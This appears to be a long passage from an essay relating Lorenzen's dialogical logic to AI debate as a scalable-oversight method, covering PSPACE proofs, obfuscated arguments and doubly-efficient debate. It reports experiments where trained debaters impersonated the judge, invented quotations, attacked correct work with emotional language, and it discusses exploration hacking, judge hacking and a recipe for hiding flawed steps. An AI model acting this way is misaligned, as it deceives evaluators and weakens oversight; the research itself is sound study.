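According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several philosophers, including Hintikka, have objected that Lorenzen's dialogues are too formal to count as real dialogues. In the standard version, players can demand reasons for a claim that contains "and" or "or", but they can't ask for a reason to believe an elementary claim such as "Bali is warm". The players therefore seem to be moving symbols by fixed rules.

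One reply is that Lorenzen and Lorenz also described material dialogues, in which elementary claims have a subject matter, and used them to introduce the connectives. But later work concentrated on formal dialogues, and Krabbe took this as a sign that these had priority after all. Saarinen considered a similar reply, that dialogues can define truth as well as validity, but still thought it most natural to see them as a "half-semantic proof procedure".

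Rahman offers a more philosophical reply, based on work by the logician Per Martin-Löf. On this view, the content of a statement is a task, which fits Lorenzen's account of the connectives. In Martin-Löf's example, a child tells his mother that he can swim, she says "show me", and he swims. A player who states "A or B" likewise takes on a task, and can understand the statement without having a winning strategy for it.

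This reply explains how statements in a dialogue can have meaning, but a judge also needs to know whether they are true. The child's claim is unusually easy to check because swimming proves it. No similar demonstration in front of the judge can settle whether the team fixed the login fault. The objection therefore matters more for AI debate than for logic, because AI debate has to reach a verdict on the facts.

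### Demanding reasons

A third reply changes the rules so that players can ask for reasons even for elementary claims. The logician Shahid Rahman and colleagues developed a version called Immanent Reasoning, in which a statement can include the evidence for it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a player who is asked for a reason to believe that Bachir Diagne is from Senegal might produce a passport. The encyclopedia calls this a local reason, meaning the evidence a player gives for a statement in a particular play. A strategic reason draws together all the possible plays and justifies the claim against every line of challenge.

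Material dialogues of this kind need separate rules for each subject. In one example, the opponent has conceded that 0 is a natural number, and the proponent claims that 2 is too. The rules require anyone who accepts that a number is natural to accept, if asked, that the next one is too. The proponent asks the opponent to accept the number after 0, and then the number after that. The proponent can then point out that 2 is defined as that second number, and the opponent has no reply.

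In Immanent Reasoning, the Socratic Rule replaces the Formal Rule. It lets the opponent demand a reason for an elementary claim, but the proponent still answers by tracing that reason to something the opponent has supplied. This suits arithmetic, where the rules can force the opponent to supply it. In the software debate, the rules would have to let Alice introduce the repair record herself. Bob could then say that somebody had forged it, and the debaters would have a new elementary claim to settle. Demanding evidence can move a dispute to something easier to check, but somebody still has to check it.

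AI researchers already use rules about which claims need support. In one prompt from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the judge must decide whether Alice's answer to a mathematical question is correct. She may use standard definitions and well-known facts from a typical undergraduate degree without proving them. If she relies on a more advanced result from elsewhere without giving a complete proof of it, the judge must mark her solution as incorrect. The judge decides which results count as advanced, and the prompt includes a warning that Alice might cite results that do not exist.

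This rule makes it harder to win with an invented theorem, but it also adds to what an honest debater must defend. Alice can cite a real theorem, apply it correctly and reach the right answer, and still lose because she did not prove the theorem. Her duty to prove it comes from the prompt's distinction between claims that need proof and claims that don't, and from the judge's opinion about which kind the theorem is, not from any connective in her answer.

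### The judge as an oracle

Mathematical work on debate usually represents the judge as an oracle, a device that answers questions without revealing how it reached its answers. In Li and colleagues' version, the oracle takes one question at a time and answers yes or no. After the debaters have narrowed their dispute for a set number of rounds, the judge rules on the single remaining claim. *How to Avoid Debate* allows the oracle to be human judgment or an external database, such as the web.

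*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) analyses a protocol that consults the oracle only when there is a dispute. One debater works through a long calculation and reports a probability for each next step. If the other debater challenges a report, the debate stops and the verifier uses the oracle to decide who is right about it. If the other debater challenges none of the reports, the debater who made them wins, so an unchallenged claim stands, as it does in the 2019 trials.

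An oracle, like Hintikka's model, supplies an answer where the connective rules don't give one. But a model is right by definition about the situation it describes, whereas a person acting as the oracle can be wrong. The proofs treat the oracle as a black box, so they can't use knowledge of how people judge or when their judgments are reliable. Li and colleagues write that all earlier theory on debate makes the same assumption. They prove that no protocol can do substantially better than theirs on the same class of problems without relaxing that assumption.

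### When the judge is wrong

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as one. Even trained judges make errors in statistical reasoning and show anchoring, which means staying too close to the first figure they hear. Carro and colleagues warn that advanced AI systems may learn to exploit judges' biases, which researchers call judge hacking. An honest debater may therefore lose even after reaching the right elementary claim and supporting it with good evidence.

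A protocol can average out a judge's random errors by asking more questions, but this doesn't correct systematic errors, where the judge is wrong in the same way every time. Buhl and colleagues list systematic errors among the gaps in their safety case and suggest letting debaters block some questions from reaching the judge.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, develops a version of this idea. It assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small share of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Alice tries to establish a claim and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may mark a small share of all possible questions, and whenever the debate reaches a marked question, he may replace the judge's answer with his own. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that would survive errors on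 any set of questions that small.

This protects the judge from arguments that depend on one lucky mistake, but it also lets Bob defeat some true claims. Suppose the team fixed all 100 reported faults and Alice says so. If Bob can mark even one question about a repair, he can reverse the verdict on it and win, just as he could by exploiting a real mistake by the judge.

A reader of the post raised a similar worry. The questions that matter to any one debate may be a tiny share of all possible questions, so Bob might be able to mark them all. Alice would then struggle to establish anything she could not prove without the judge's help.

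The judge's errors are also hard to measure. A person might be wrong about only 1% of the questions people normally ask, but trained debaters choose which questions reach the judge, and they might steer towards that 1%. The post recommends no single solution. It notes that researchers can observe which questions trained debaters produce, but would still need to support the assumption that people answer nearly all of them correctly. For some questions, researchers could check the judge's answers against those of a larger team with more time and expertise.

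### When the stronger side knows more

Theories of debate generally assume that AI systems are stronger than the judge because they can compute more. A debater can often easily turn this kind of advantage into evidence. A debater that says a large number is not prime can give two factors, and the judge only has to multiply them.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* argues that an AI system's advantage is more likely to come from facts it has learned than from an ability to solve intractable problems. The argument starts from the extended Church–Turing thesis, a widely held principle whose modern form implies that a quantum computer could efficiently imitate any physical computer. If this is right, even a very capable AI system is unlikely to solve the hardest cases of the hardest problems. The paper's example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold appears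 to solve an intractable problem, but it probably relies on having learned which kinds of protein occur in nature.

Learned knowledge may be hard to defend step by step. Barnes and colleagues found a small example when they tried a question about the strange behaviour of slinkies, the coiled spring toys. Videos clearly showed what happens, but neither the debaters nor the researchers could easily explain why. They dropped the question because they did not expect debate to work when a debater has evidence for an answer but no explanation of it. The honest debater would win if the rules accepted the video as a reason, but could not defend its true claim if they demanded an explanation.

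Experiments suggest that debate helps most when a debater can show the judge the knowledge the judge lacks. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reviews earlier tests in which the debaters could read a passage and the judge could not. Debate could do better than a single adviser in these tests because the debaters quoted the relevant evidence. Tests in areas such as mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge's main disadvantage was weaker reasoning, found smaller gains over a single adviser. Neither kind of test covers a debater whose knowledge comes from millions of examples that it cannot quote.

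The debaters may also not know what will persuade the judge. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* models training as a long series of questions. On each one, a proposer gives an answer, a responder argues against it, and the judge announces a verdict. The debaters know which kinds of judge are possible but not which one they face, and they never see the true answers. They must work out from the verdicts alone both what is true and which arguments the judge accepts.

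In this setting, a few wrong verdicts can do a lot of damage. In one example, the answer is either yes to every question or no to every question, but for each question one pair of arguments leads the judge to the wrong conclusion. If the judge is otherwise consistent, cooperating debaters can keep their expected number of wrong answers below nine, however many questions they face. But if some verdicts are corrupted at random, the expected number of wrong answers can be at least one and a half times the number of corrupted verdicts, whatever strategy the debaters use.

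The general result is worse, because for some problems the number of mistakes grows in proportion to d times k, where d is the number of mistakes the best fixed strategy would make with a reliable judge and k is the number of corrupted verdicts. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answers apart from k corrupted ones, good methods make only slightly more than k mistakes when k is large. This is a worst-case result and does not show that every debate is so fragile, but it means that a low error rate among judges does not guarantee a low error rate in the systems they train.

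The same paper finds that opposition between the debaters can itself slow learning. In one constructed case, opposed debaters can get half of the questions wrong, while cooperating ones get at most one wrong. But the cooperating debaters share the goal of giving true answers. The designers of debate can't assume that two systems will have that goal, so they set them against each other. If the two cooperated to deceive the judge, nobody would challenge their claims.

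## Winning against every opponent move

Debate helps only if the debaters oppose each other well. The proponent of "p and (p implies p)" wins only by luck, when the opponent asks for "p implies p" instead of p. A debater defending a bad answer could get lucky in the same way if the other debater attacked its strongest part and left its weakest part alone.

### From one play to a strategy

Logicians draw a strategy for the proponent as a tree. The tree has one branch for the planned move at each of the proponent's turns, and a branch for every move the rules allow at each of the opponent's turns. Each path from the thesis to the end of a branch is one possible play, and the strategy is winning if the proponent wins on every path.

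For "p and (p implies p)", the tree splits at the first move because the opponent may ask for either half. If the opponent asks for the left half, the proponent cannot avoid losing, so the proponent has no winning strategy. For "(p and q) or (p implies p)", the proponent chooses first and can keep only the branch that starts with "p implies p". The opponent then has just one move, so the winning strategy is a single path.

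The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic* explains why winning a play cannot amount to validity. Every play is finite, so anyone can check who won it, but no procedure can determine, for every formula built with "every" and "some", whether it is valid.

In 1985 the logician Walter Felscher gave the first correct and complete proof that the proponent has a winning strategy exactly when the thesis is provable in constructive logic. Nicolas Clerbout proved the corresponding result for classical logic in 2014, using the looser procedure with repetition ranks. One of the two players always has a winning strategy, so a good enough opponent can always defeat a thesis that is not valid.

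Many real arguments fall between a single play and a winning strategy. Krabbe suggests letting an opponent who has lost on one half of an "and" go back and ask for the other half. A whole play then becomes one chain of arguments in a longer discussion. Drawing on work by Else Barth and Jo Martens, Krabbe ranks the kinds of success a proponent can have. From weakest to strongest, they are winning one chain, winning every chain the opponent can think to raise, having a strategy that would beat anyone who granted the same concessions, and having a strategy that works whatever the opponent has conceded.

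Krabbe is willing to say that a debater who wins every chain the opponent raises has won the discussion, even though challenges this opponent did not think of remain unanswered. It is a mistake to claim more than that, for example that answering one person's objections proves the thesis.

An AI debate follows one line of argument, so winning one is, by itself, closest to winning a single chain of moves in a Lorenzen dialogue. Its designers want the result to show much more, for a reason drawn from computer science.

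### Perfect play and the PSPACE theorem

To see what debate could achieve in theory, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a fast computer program. The program must run in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. The yes-or-no problems that such a program can solve unaided form a class called P. If Alice may show the program one piece of evidence, such as the solution to a puzzle, it can settle the problems in a larger class called NP.

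A debate adds Bob's reply, then Alice's reply to Bob, and so on. If the number of turns may grow polynomially too, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues prove that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate gives the right answer.

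The proof is short because the main step was already known. Any PSPACE problem can be rewritten as a statement of the form

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

where q is the question and H is the judge's final check. In words, there is a first move such that, for every reply, there is a further move, and so on, such that the check succeeds. Irving and colleagues give each "there is" to Alice and each "for every" to Bob. This is the same ownership as in the connective rules.

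For example, suppose x, y and z can each be true or false, and Alice defends the statement "There is an x such that, for every y, there is a z such that at least one of x and y is true, and exactly one of y and z is true." Alice sets x, then Bob sets y, then Alice sets z, and the judge checks the two conditions.

| Alice sets x | Bob sets y | Alice's best z | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | False | Alice wins |
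| True | False | True | Alice wins |
| False | True | False | Alice wins |
| False | False | Either | Bob wins |

Alice can always win by making x true and then giving z the opposite value from y. She has a winning strategy, so the statement is true. The judge sees only one of the game's eight possible endings. If Alice makes x true, Bob makes y false and Alice makes z true, the judge checks only those three values.

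That one check is reliable only if both players play well. Suppose the first condition required both x and y to be true. The statement would then be false, because Bob could defeat it by making y false. But if he carelessly made y true, Alice could make x true and z false and pass the check. The judge would then accept a false statement despite checking the values correctly.

The amount of checking the judge avoids grows quickly as the game gets longer. A game with 40 letters has more than a trillion possible endings, but the judge still checks only one list of 40 values.

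Irving and colleagues also describe a debate about how many primes there are up to a very large number. Alice states the total and the number of primes in the lower half, which fixes the number in the upper half by subtraction. If her total is wrong, her figure for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob picks that half. With a limit of about a billion, about 30 rounds of halving narrow the dispute to a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Bob's choice works like the challenger's choice at "and", since Alice has committed to both figures. If she tells the truth throughout, Bob cannot win whichever halves he picks.

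The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the designer can pick a judge to suit the problem. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect trainable systems to solve everything in PSPACE. A debater with limited computing power may fail to find a winning move that exists. The debates in the theorem are closer to Hintikka's games than to Lorenzen's, because they end with a check of whether the last claim is true.

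### Three guarantees

Researchers can mean different things when they say honesty wins a debate. Their guarantees rest on different assumptions about the opponent and the questions.

| Guarantee | What it promises | What can undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant | One strategy wins whatever the opponent does | No legal move by the opponent |
| Stackelberg | Honesty pays when one player commits to a strategy and the other makes the best reply to it | A player who does not choose the best strategy |
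| Average | The answers are right on most questions | Questions that fall among the exceptions |

Lorenzen requires the proponent to be able to win against every opponent move, which matches the dominant guarantee. A proponent who wins on 99 out of 100 paths does not have a winning strategy, because the opponent can take the remaining path every time. The guarantee also has to hold for the thesis under discussion, so success with other theses does not make up for failure with this one. Li and colleagues propose debate rules meant to provide the same guarantee.

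The Stackelberg guarantee is named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied games in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower then picks the best reply. When the players' rewards are not exact opposites, a strategy that works against the follower's best reply may fail against another. For example, a tax office might announce that it will audit one return in ten, expecting this to deter most cheats. The plan works if taxpayers weigh the risk sensibly, but not if they cheat regardless. In a zero-sum game, the follower's best reply is also the one that hurts the leader most, so a plan that works against that reply works against every other.

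Prover-estimator debate, in which one debater offers sub-claims and the other estimates their probabilities, relies on a guarantee of this kind. According to the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the requirement is that both debaters should be honest when each plays its best response. The guarantee does not cover debates in which the opponent plays badly.

A guarantee about the average error rate allows some wrong answers. In a 2025 safety case published by UK AISI, Buhl and colleagues aim to show that a system trained through debate makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases. At an error rate of 1%, a system that answers 10,000 questions could get 100 wrong. That may be tolerable if no small group of mistakes can do much damage.

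The safety case therefore covers only a low-stakes use. An AI agent does research in an offline data centre for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The operators then reset the data centre, which makes it harder for the agent to build a harmful plan over many sessions. A developer would have to show that causing a disaster takes more bad actions than the error rate allows. Lorenzen's proponent has no allowance for error, but its task is much narrower.

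### Why winning should count for anything

Hodges asked why the existence of a winning strategy should explain or justify anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Games* calls this the Dawkins question, after the biologist Richard Dawkins, who raised a similar question about games that model evolution. An answer has to describe a realistic situation in which someone is trying to do something understandable, and doing it is the same as winning the game.

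Lorenzen claimed that his games justified both constructive and classical logic, but according to the encyclopedia, he never gave an answer of this kind. Logicians shaped the rules so that winning strategies would match provable statements, so the match does not supply that answer. Krabbe, who defends the games, admits that most people who study them are pleased when their rules yield constructive logic, and that they want at least some well-known logic so that they can prove and publish a completeness theorem. If they found a winning strategy for an invalid thesis, they would presumably change the rules rather than the logic.

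Some logical games do have a clear purpose. In one devised by Pavel Pudlák, an attorney questions a guilty defendant who is willing to lie. The attorney wins by forcing the defendant to contradict an earlier answer. Logicians take for granted that the attorney can always win, and ask how much of the record the attorney has to keep to win.

Krabbe gives a similar example for Lorenzen's dialogues, again with a critic and a religious believer. The critic proposes that if God is omnipotent, God can create a stone that God cannot lift. If the critic can show this using only what the believer has conceded, the believer cannot keep the original position and also reject the awkward consequence. The critic only has to meet this believer's challenges, and does not have to believe the thesis or prove it to everyone.

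Another reply starts from what it means to assert something. *Dialogical Logic* compares these dialogues to a "game of giving and asking for reasons", a phrase from the philosopher Robert Brandom. On this view, anyone who asserts something takes on a duty to support it when asked, and a winning strategy shows that the speaker can always do so. This gives people who make assertions a reason to care about winning. The reply still assumes that the rules require the right reasons.

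AI debate trains debaters to win, but its designers want true answers, so they need a reason to think the winning answer will be true. The PSPACE theorem provides one for an ideal case, where both debaters play perfectly and the judge's final check is always correct.

Krabbe's story is less helpful here. If Alice shows that Bob cannot reject her answer without giving up something he has conceded, the judge learns only that her answer is true if his concessions are. A judge that makes mistakes may also reward a debater for something other than being right, depending on the strategies that debaters learn.

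### What self-play learned with a perfect judge

Xu and Lieberherr (2020), in *Solving QSAT problems with neural MCTS*, tested whether systems could learn winning strategies when the final check was always correct. They used 20 statements, ten true and ten false, like the example with x, y and z but with 21 letters each. One player tried to make the final check succeed and the other to make it fail. Both started with only the rules and learned by playing each other, using the method behind AlphaZero. Each player had its own neural network, because a shared network had trouble telling the two players' positions apart.

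Xu and Lieberherr first looked at which player came to dominate, which gave the right verdict on all 20 statements. They then matched the player that should have been able to win every game against a program that tried every possible series of opposing moves. With 10 or 11 moves for each player, this took roughly 1,000 to 2,000 games per statement.

A player with a winning strategy would have scored 100%. The players averaged 87% on the true statements and 85% on the false ones, although they scored 100% on some statements. Beating the usual opponent most of the time was enough to reveal the right answer, but a thorough opponent could still find winning replies.

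Self-play can leave such gaps because each player adapts to the opponent it meets. If one player gets far ahead, it is under little pressure to improve, and the weaker one gets no useful feedback because it loses whatever it does. Xu and Lieberherr found that their search method often overcame this problem by making the weaker player try random moves.

Xu and Lieberherr's way of checking for gaps would not work for long debates. Every extra true-or-false choice for the opponent doubles the number of games to test, and nobody could list all the replies available in ordinary language. They also could not read the learned strategy out of the neural network and check it directly.

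### What debaters learn with an imperfect judge

Language models that debate before another language model can also win by exploiting the judge's mistakes. Still, early results were encouraging: in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found that training debaters to win raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points. Training a single adviser to persuade the judge brought no such improvement.

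*Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, by Wells, Velja and colleagues (July 2026), reported mixed results from training models through debate on competition mathematics. One copy of a model proposed a solution, another criticised it, and a judge accepted or rejected the solution. The debaters could choose what to argue at the start, whereas in many earlier experiments researchers assigned some of them a wrong answer to defend. The researchers compared debate with rewarding the proposer directly for correct answers and with rewarding it for persuading the judge with no critic present.

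With a weak judge, debate produced correct solutions more often than persuasion without a critic, but less often than rewarding correct answers directly. In the four-turn version, however, the judge became much less reliable after the first 50 training steps. It increasingly rejected correct solutions because the critic had learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotional language. The critic often agreed at first that the solution looked correct, then denounced it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. A stronger judge stayed reliable for longer but showed the same trend.

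The proposer kept improving even while the judge was rejecting its correct work. Wells and colleagues suggest that a good solution was still its best chance of winning. They blame the critic's behaviour on the rules, which rewarded the critic only when the judge rejected the solution and also gave it the last word. The accuracy comparison came from a single random seed, and the researchers had worked more on the debate prompts than on the prompts for persuasion without a critic. Still, training made the proposer more likely to be right without making it more likely to win when it was right, although the two are usually linked in the theory of debate.

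The judge did better in the Google DeepMind experiments in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026). Alice solved a mathematics problem and Bob criticised her solution. When Alice trained without Bob, she learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 60% of the way through training she did this in almost every answer, and her rewards rose as her accuracy fell. With Bob present, she did not use these tricks, and the judge stayed reliable for much longer.

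Alice's best accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it. Training directly on correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. In another test, the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, but the rewards for winning brought her accuracy back to about the same peak, so for Alice, at least, it was usually easier to win with correct answers.

Bob's incentives were less well matched to the truth. With no limit on the length of his criticisms, he wrote more and more and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long answers. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle mistake. Even with a limit, Bob rarely conceded by the end of training, although one version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions. Before a deliberately weakened judge, he invented quotations from Alice. Letting her reply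 made that judge more reliable, though she too used capital letters and accusations.

The same researchers tested whether Bob could learn to win by telling the truth. He learned to classify solutions accurately as correct or incorrect when they rewarded him for that, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. An honest debater may therefore know the right answer and still lack a way to win with it. The researchers suspect that the judge was too stubborn or too inconsistent for Bob to learn much from it.

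They also paired Alice and Bob with opponents from slightly earlier and later in training. After about 40% of training, the win rates were fairly stable and neither player seemed to be cycling through the same strategies, which is some evidence that learning had stabilized. But these opponents came from the same training run, at most 5% of the training process away, so the test could not rule out a very different opponent with a winning reply.

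### Whether the critic needs training

The evidence conflicts on whether training the critic helps, as it should if debate works by exposing an answer to the strongest possible opponent. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, imitated training by generating up to 20 answers to each of ten coding questions and keeping those that did best. Choosing answers the judge favoured raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect, but optimising the critic as well produced only small, statistically insignificant gains.

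The Google DeepMind researchers concluded the opposite, that Alice and Bob have to learn together, after preliminary tests in which debate with an untrained critic did no better than training without a critic. The two groups used different tasks and methods, and selecting among a model's existing answers cannot reveal tactics that the model would discover only through long training. Gould and colleagues' result may show that an ordinary critic catches most ordinary mistakes, but it gives little indication of how that critic would fare against a proposer that had trained for months to evade it.

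Prover-estimator debate has also had problems in training. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models on this protocol with tasks that required reasoning over long texts. They designed the rewards to follow the theory, but the models repeatedly settled on strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or no longer provided useful information. The theory's guarantee only covers behavior at equilibrium, so it is little help if training leads somewhere else.

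### Moves that training never tries

Debaters may stop improving even though a better strategy exists, either because they never came across it or because they deliberately avoided it. UK AISI uses the term "exploration hacking" for the deliberate case, in which a model avoids trying something that would earn a high reward so that training can't reinforce it. For example, Bob might know a good objection to Alice's answer but never use it, because he doesn't want people to learn about it. Alice would then seem able to answer every objection.

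The safety case therefore depends on an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the models are not passing up large rewards. UK AISI says that nobody yet knows how to get a robust one. One of its suggestions is to hold Alice's strategy fixed and keep training Bob against her. If her rewards do not fall much, this is evidence that she was not holding back. Another is to generate many answers from a trusted model, pick the best, and use its score to estimate how much reward a debater should have been able to find.

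Such tests come closer to Lorenzen's demand than a record of past wins, because they look for replies that the opponent has not yet made. In a formal dialogue, the rules determine the opponent's legal moves and the winner of each play. A debate's designers have to search for strong replies, and they rely on the judge's verdicts to tell which replies are strong. UK AISI notes that more exploration does not necessarily help if the reward is a poor guide. The critic that agreed with a correct solution and then denounced it had explored well enough to find a winning move, but the judge should not have rewarded that move.

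## Honest debaters who cannot name the example or find the flaw

Training cannot enable a debater to make a winning move that takes more computation than it can do. The PSPACE theorem avoids this problem by assuming debaters have unlimited computing power, but real debaters can face it whenever they have to name an example or find a flaw.

### A true claim without a witness

Suppose Alice says that some pair of people in a room of 367 share a birthday. She must be right, because there are only 366 possible birthdays, including 29 February. But the rule for "some" requires her to name a pair if Bob asks for one. If she doesn't know anybody's birthday, she has to guess among 67,161 pairs.

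In an ordinary crowd, around 180 of those pairs would match, so a blind guess would be right about once in 365 tries. In the worst case, only one pair matches. Either way, Alice will almost certainly lose, even though she can prove her claim. Anyone who had seen the birth certificates could name a matching pair, so a winning strategy exists, but Alice cannot carry it out.

The right to answer again helps Alice only if Bob's replies give her information. Suppose Bob has to give both people's real birthdays whenever he rejects a pair. She can keep naming people she has not yet asked about. After 184 wrong guesses she knows all 367 birthdays, so her 185th answer wins. If Bob only has to say "no", she might need to try every pair.

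Rewording the claim does not help either. Alice could say it is not true that every pair has different birthdays. To challenge this, Bob has to state that every pair does. But Alice can challenge his "every" only by naming a pair, so she still has to find one that shares a birthday. The connective rules do not let her point out that there are more people than dates.

### A false claim without a known exception

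The challenger has the same trouble with "and" and "every". Choosing which half of an "and" to test helps Bob only if he knows which one is false. Barnes and colleagues ran into this problem in their 2019 trials and described three cases where an honest debater cannot tell which half is false.

In one example, the question is whether any string of 0s and 1s passes a certain test. The honest debater has a general argument that such a string exists, but neither debater knows which string it is. The liar says there is none and splits the claim into two cases: no string starting with 0 passes, and no string starting with 1 passes. One of these must be false, but the honest debater has to pick at random. The liar then splits the chosen case by the second digit, and so on. If the strings have 20 digits and only one passes, random choices lead to it about once in a million debates. In the rest,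 the judge checks a string that fails the test, and the liar wins.

Another case resembles the prime-counting debate, where Bob could always pick the half with the wrong count. Suppose the debaters can count exactly only over short ranges and must estimate over long ones, but both know the correct total for the whole range. The liar states a total that is eight too high, then estimates the count for each half and raises both estimates equally so that they add up to the false total. The count for each half is now about four too high, which the honest debater cannot distinguish from ordinary estimation error.

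After three halvings, the count for the remaining range is only about one too high, and each further random choice has an even chance of picking the half without the error. If the whole range contains 1,024 short stretches, the honest debater will reach a stretch with a false count in only about one of every 128 debates.

The third case came from a real practice debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. Elizabeth Barnes played both sides. She believed that, without friction, the water must squirt equally far from both pipes, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. For the dishonest side, she used Bernoulli's principle, by which the pressure in a fluid is lower where it flows faster. This seemed to show that the pressure was higher in one pipe, so its water would squirt further. She was fairly sure the argument was wrong but could not find the faulty step.

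A judge might still have preferred the argument about perpetual motion, which is simpler. But Barnes and colleagues wanted the judge to rule on one very small claim instead, because they expected this to work better in unfamiliar subjects than weighing two large arguments against each other.

### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano described the general problem behind these cases in *Debate update* (December 2020). An obfuscated argument has a few wrong steps among so many that random checks will probably miss them. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither can efficiently find the flaw.

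Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two unknown primes. An honest debater can show that it has smaller factors without finding them, by applying a test for primes and proving that the test works. The liar replies that the number has no prime factor below some value X and none above it, choosing X so that the debaters consider the two halves of this claim equally likely to be false. The honest debater knows that at least one half is false, but reliably telling which would amount to factoring the number. The liar can likewise claim that some step in the honest debater's proof must be wrong, but that it is hard to say which.

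Barnes and Christiano did not expect this trick to work on a judge. The honest debater could explain that checking a proof about a test is much easier than factoring a huge number, so failing to find a mistake in the proof is better evidence that there is none. Barnes and Christiano worried more about physics, where they could build obfuscated arguments for every question they had been studying and saw no obvious way to tell them from honest ones.

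Honest arguments in physics could also be long and fragile. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out two, and each had about 30 claims with less than half of the argument filled in. At the ends of the branches, the two sides' estimates differed by at most about four percentage points (100% against 96%). The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask. But they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in the dishonest arguments, so they may have overestimated how well the flaws were hidden.

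They also gave a method for hiding a flaw using only "if". Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim, F. She picks an unrelated claim, A, that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both A and "if A then F". One of these must be false, but Bob does not know which. If he questions A, she supports it with two more claims that use another uncertain statement, B. If he questions "if A then F", she does the same with C. After two rounds of splitting, Alice's argument rests on four claims.

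| Alice's claim | When it is false |
|---|---|
| If B then A | B is true and A is false |
| If (if B then A), then A | A and B are both false |
| If C, then (if A then F) | A and C are both true |
| If (if C, then (if A then F)), then (if A then F) | A is true and C is false |

Exactly one of the four claims is false, whatever the truth about A, B and C, and each is equally likely to be it. After ten rounds there would be 1,024 claims, with still only one of them false. Bob may choose which claim to question, but he has no basis for choosing.

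Lorenzen's connective rules would block this recipe, because they break F down only into its own parts, while Alice brings in A, B and C from outside. But an honest debater often needs outside claims, such as a repair record that shows the team fixed a fault. A debate that allowed only the parts of the original claim would exclude most evidence as well as this recipe.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters have limited computing power, a judge can trust only conclusions that the debaters could verify with their own resources. This was a large setback for the theory because it reduces the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to MA, where a prover supplies one proof of manageable length and a verifier checks it quickly using random choices.

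### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents rules that give an honest debater a winning strategy it can carry out. "Doubly-efficient" means that the work stays manageable for both the honest debater and the judge.

The debate is about the result of following a set of instructions. For example, to find out whether caffeine helps college students learn, the instructions might be to search for studies, drop any with clear flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured exam performance after at least six weeks, and combine the results statistically. Some of these steps are mechanical, but others, such as deciding whether a study has a clear flaw, call for human judgement, and the debaters have to predict what a person would say.

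The simplest version, which assumes that people always give the same answer to the same question, works as follows.

1. Alice writes out every step of the work and the answer it leads to.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step against the earlier material it depends on, using at most one human judgement. Alice wins if the step is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

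If Alice's answer is correct, she can follow the instructions properly, and any step Bob names will pass. If her answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong too, and Bob can find it by following the instructions himself and comparing his work with hers. Either way, the honest player can win with little more work than solving the problem once, even if the dishonest player has unlimited computing power.

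The judge can have very little work to do. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of debating the output of a circuit, a calculation built from simple "and" and "or" steps called gates. In the first, the debaters trace a path back from the output, and the choice at each "and" or "or" gate goes to the same side as under the connective rules. In the second, Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob names one he says is wrong.

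For a circuit with a million gates in 1,000 layers, the judge has to read about 1,000 bits to follow the path, but only about 23 to check the gate Bob names. Twenty of these bits give the gate's location, and the other three are its output and two inputs. But Alice has to write down a million values to save the judge this reading.

People often disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also designed a version in which Alice predicts the probability of each human answer. She might predict a three-quarters chance that a person would find a clear flaw in a certain study. The debaters then jointly generate a random number that neither can rig, and use it with her prediction to decide whether the study counts as flawed. If Bob disputes the prediction, the judge asks many people and checks whether about three-quarters of them see a clear flaw.

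The number of people the judge must ask depends on how much the final answer could change if the probabilities were slightly off. The protocol measures this with a number K, and the required number of judgements grows with the square of K. If K stays fixed as the task gets longer, so does the number of judgements, but that number can still be very large. With K equal to 1, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million judgements of the disputed step, far too many for practical use. If K grows as fast as the square root of the number of steps, the protocol no longer guarantees a real saving.

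The judge needs these human answers only during training. Afterwards, users can run the same debate without a judge and accept Alice's answer unless Bob points out a flaw.

The rules cover any task that a person could check by reading the whole record, however long that would take. They also cover tasks where Alice must propose and defend a solution, such as her own plan for the caffeine review. However, the guarantee counts only the work of checking a solution and assumes that the honest debater already has one. It would not help Alice find two people with the same birthday unless someone gave her the list of birthdays.

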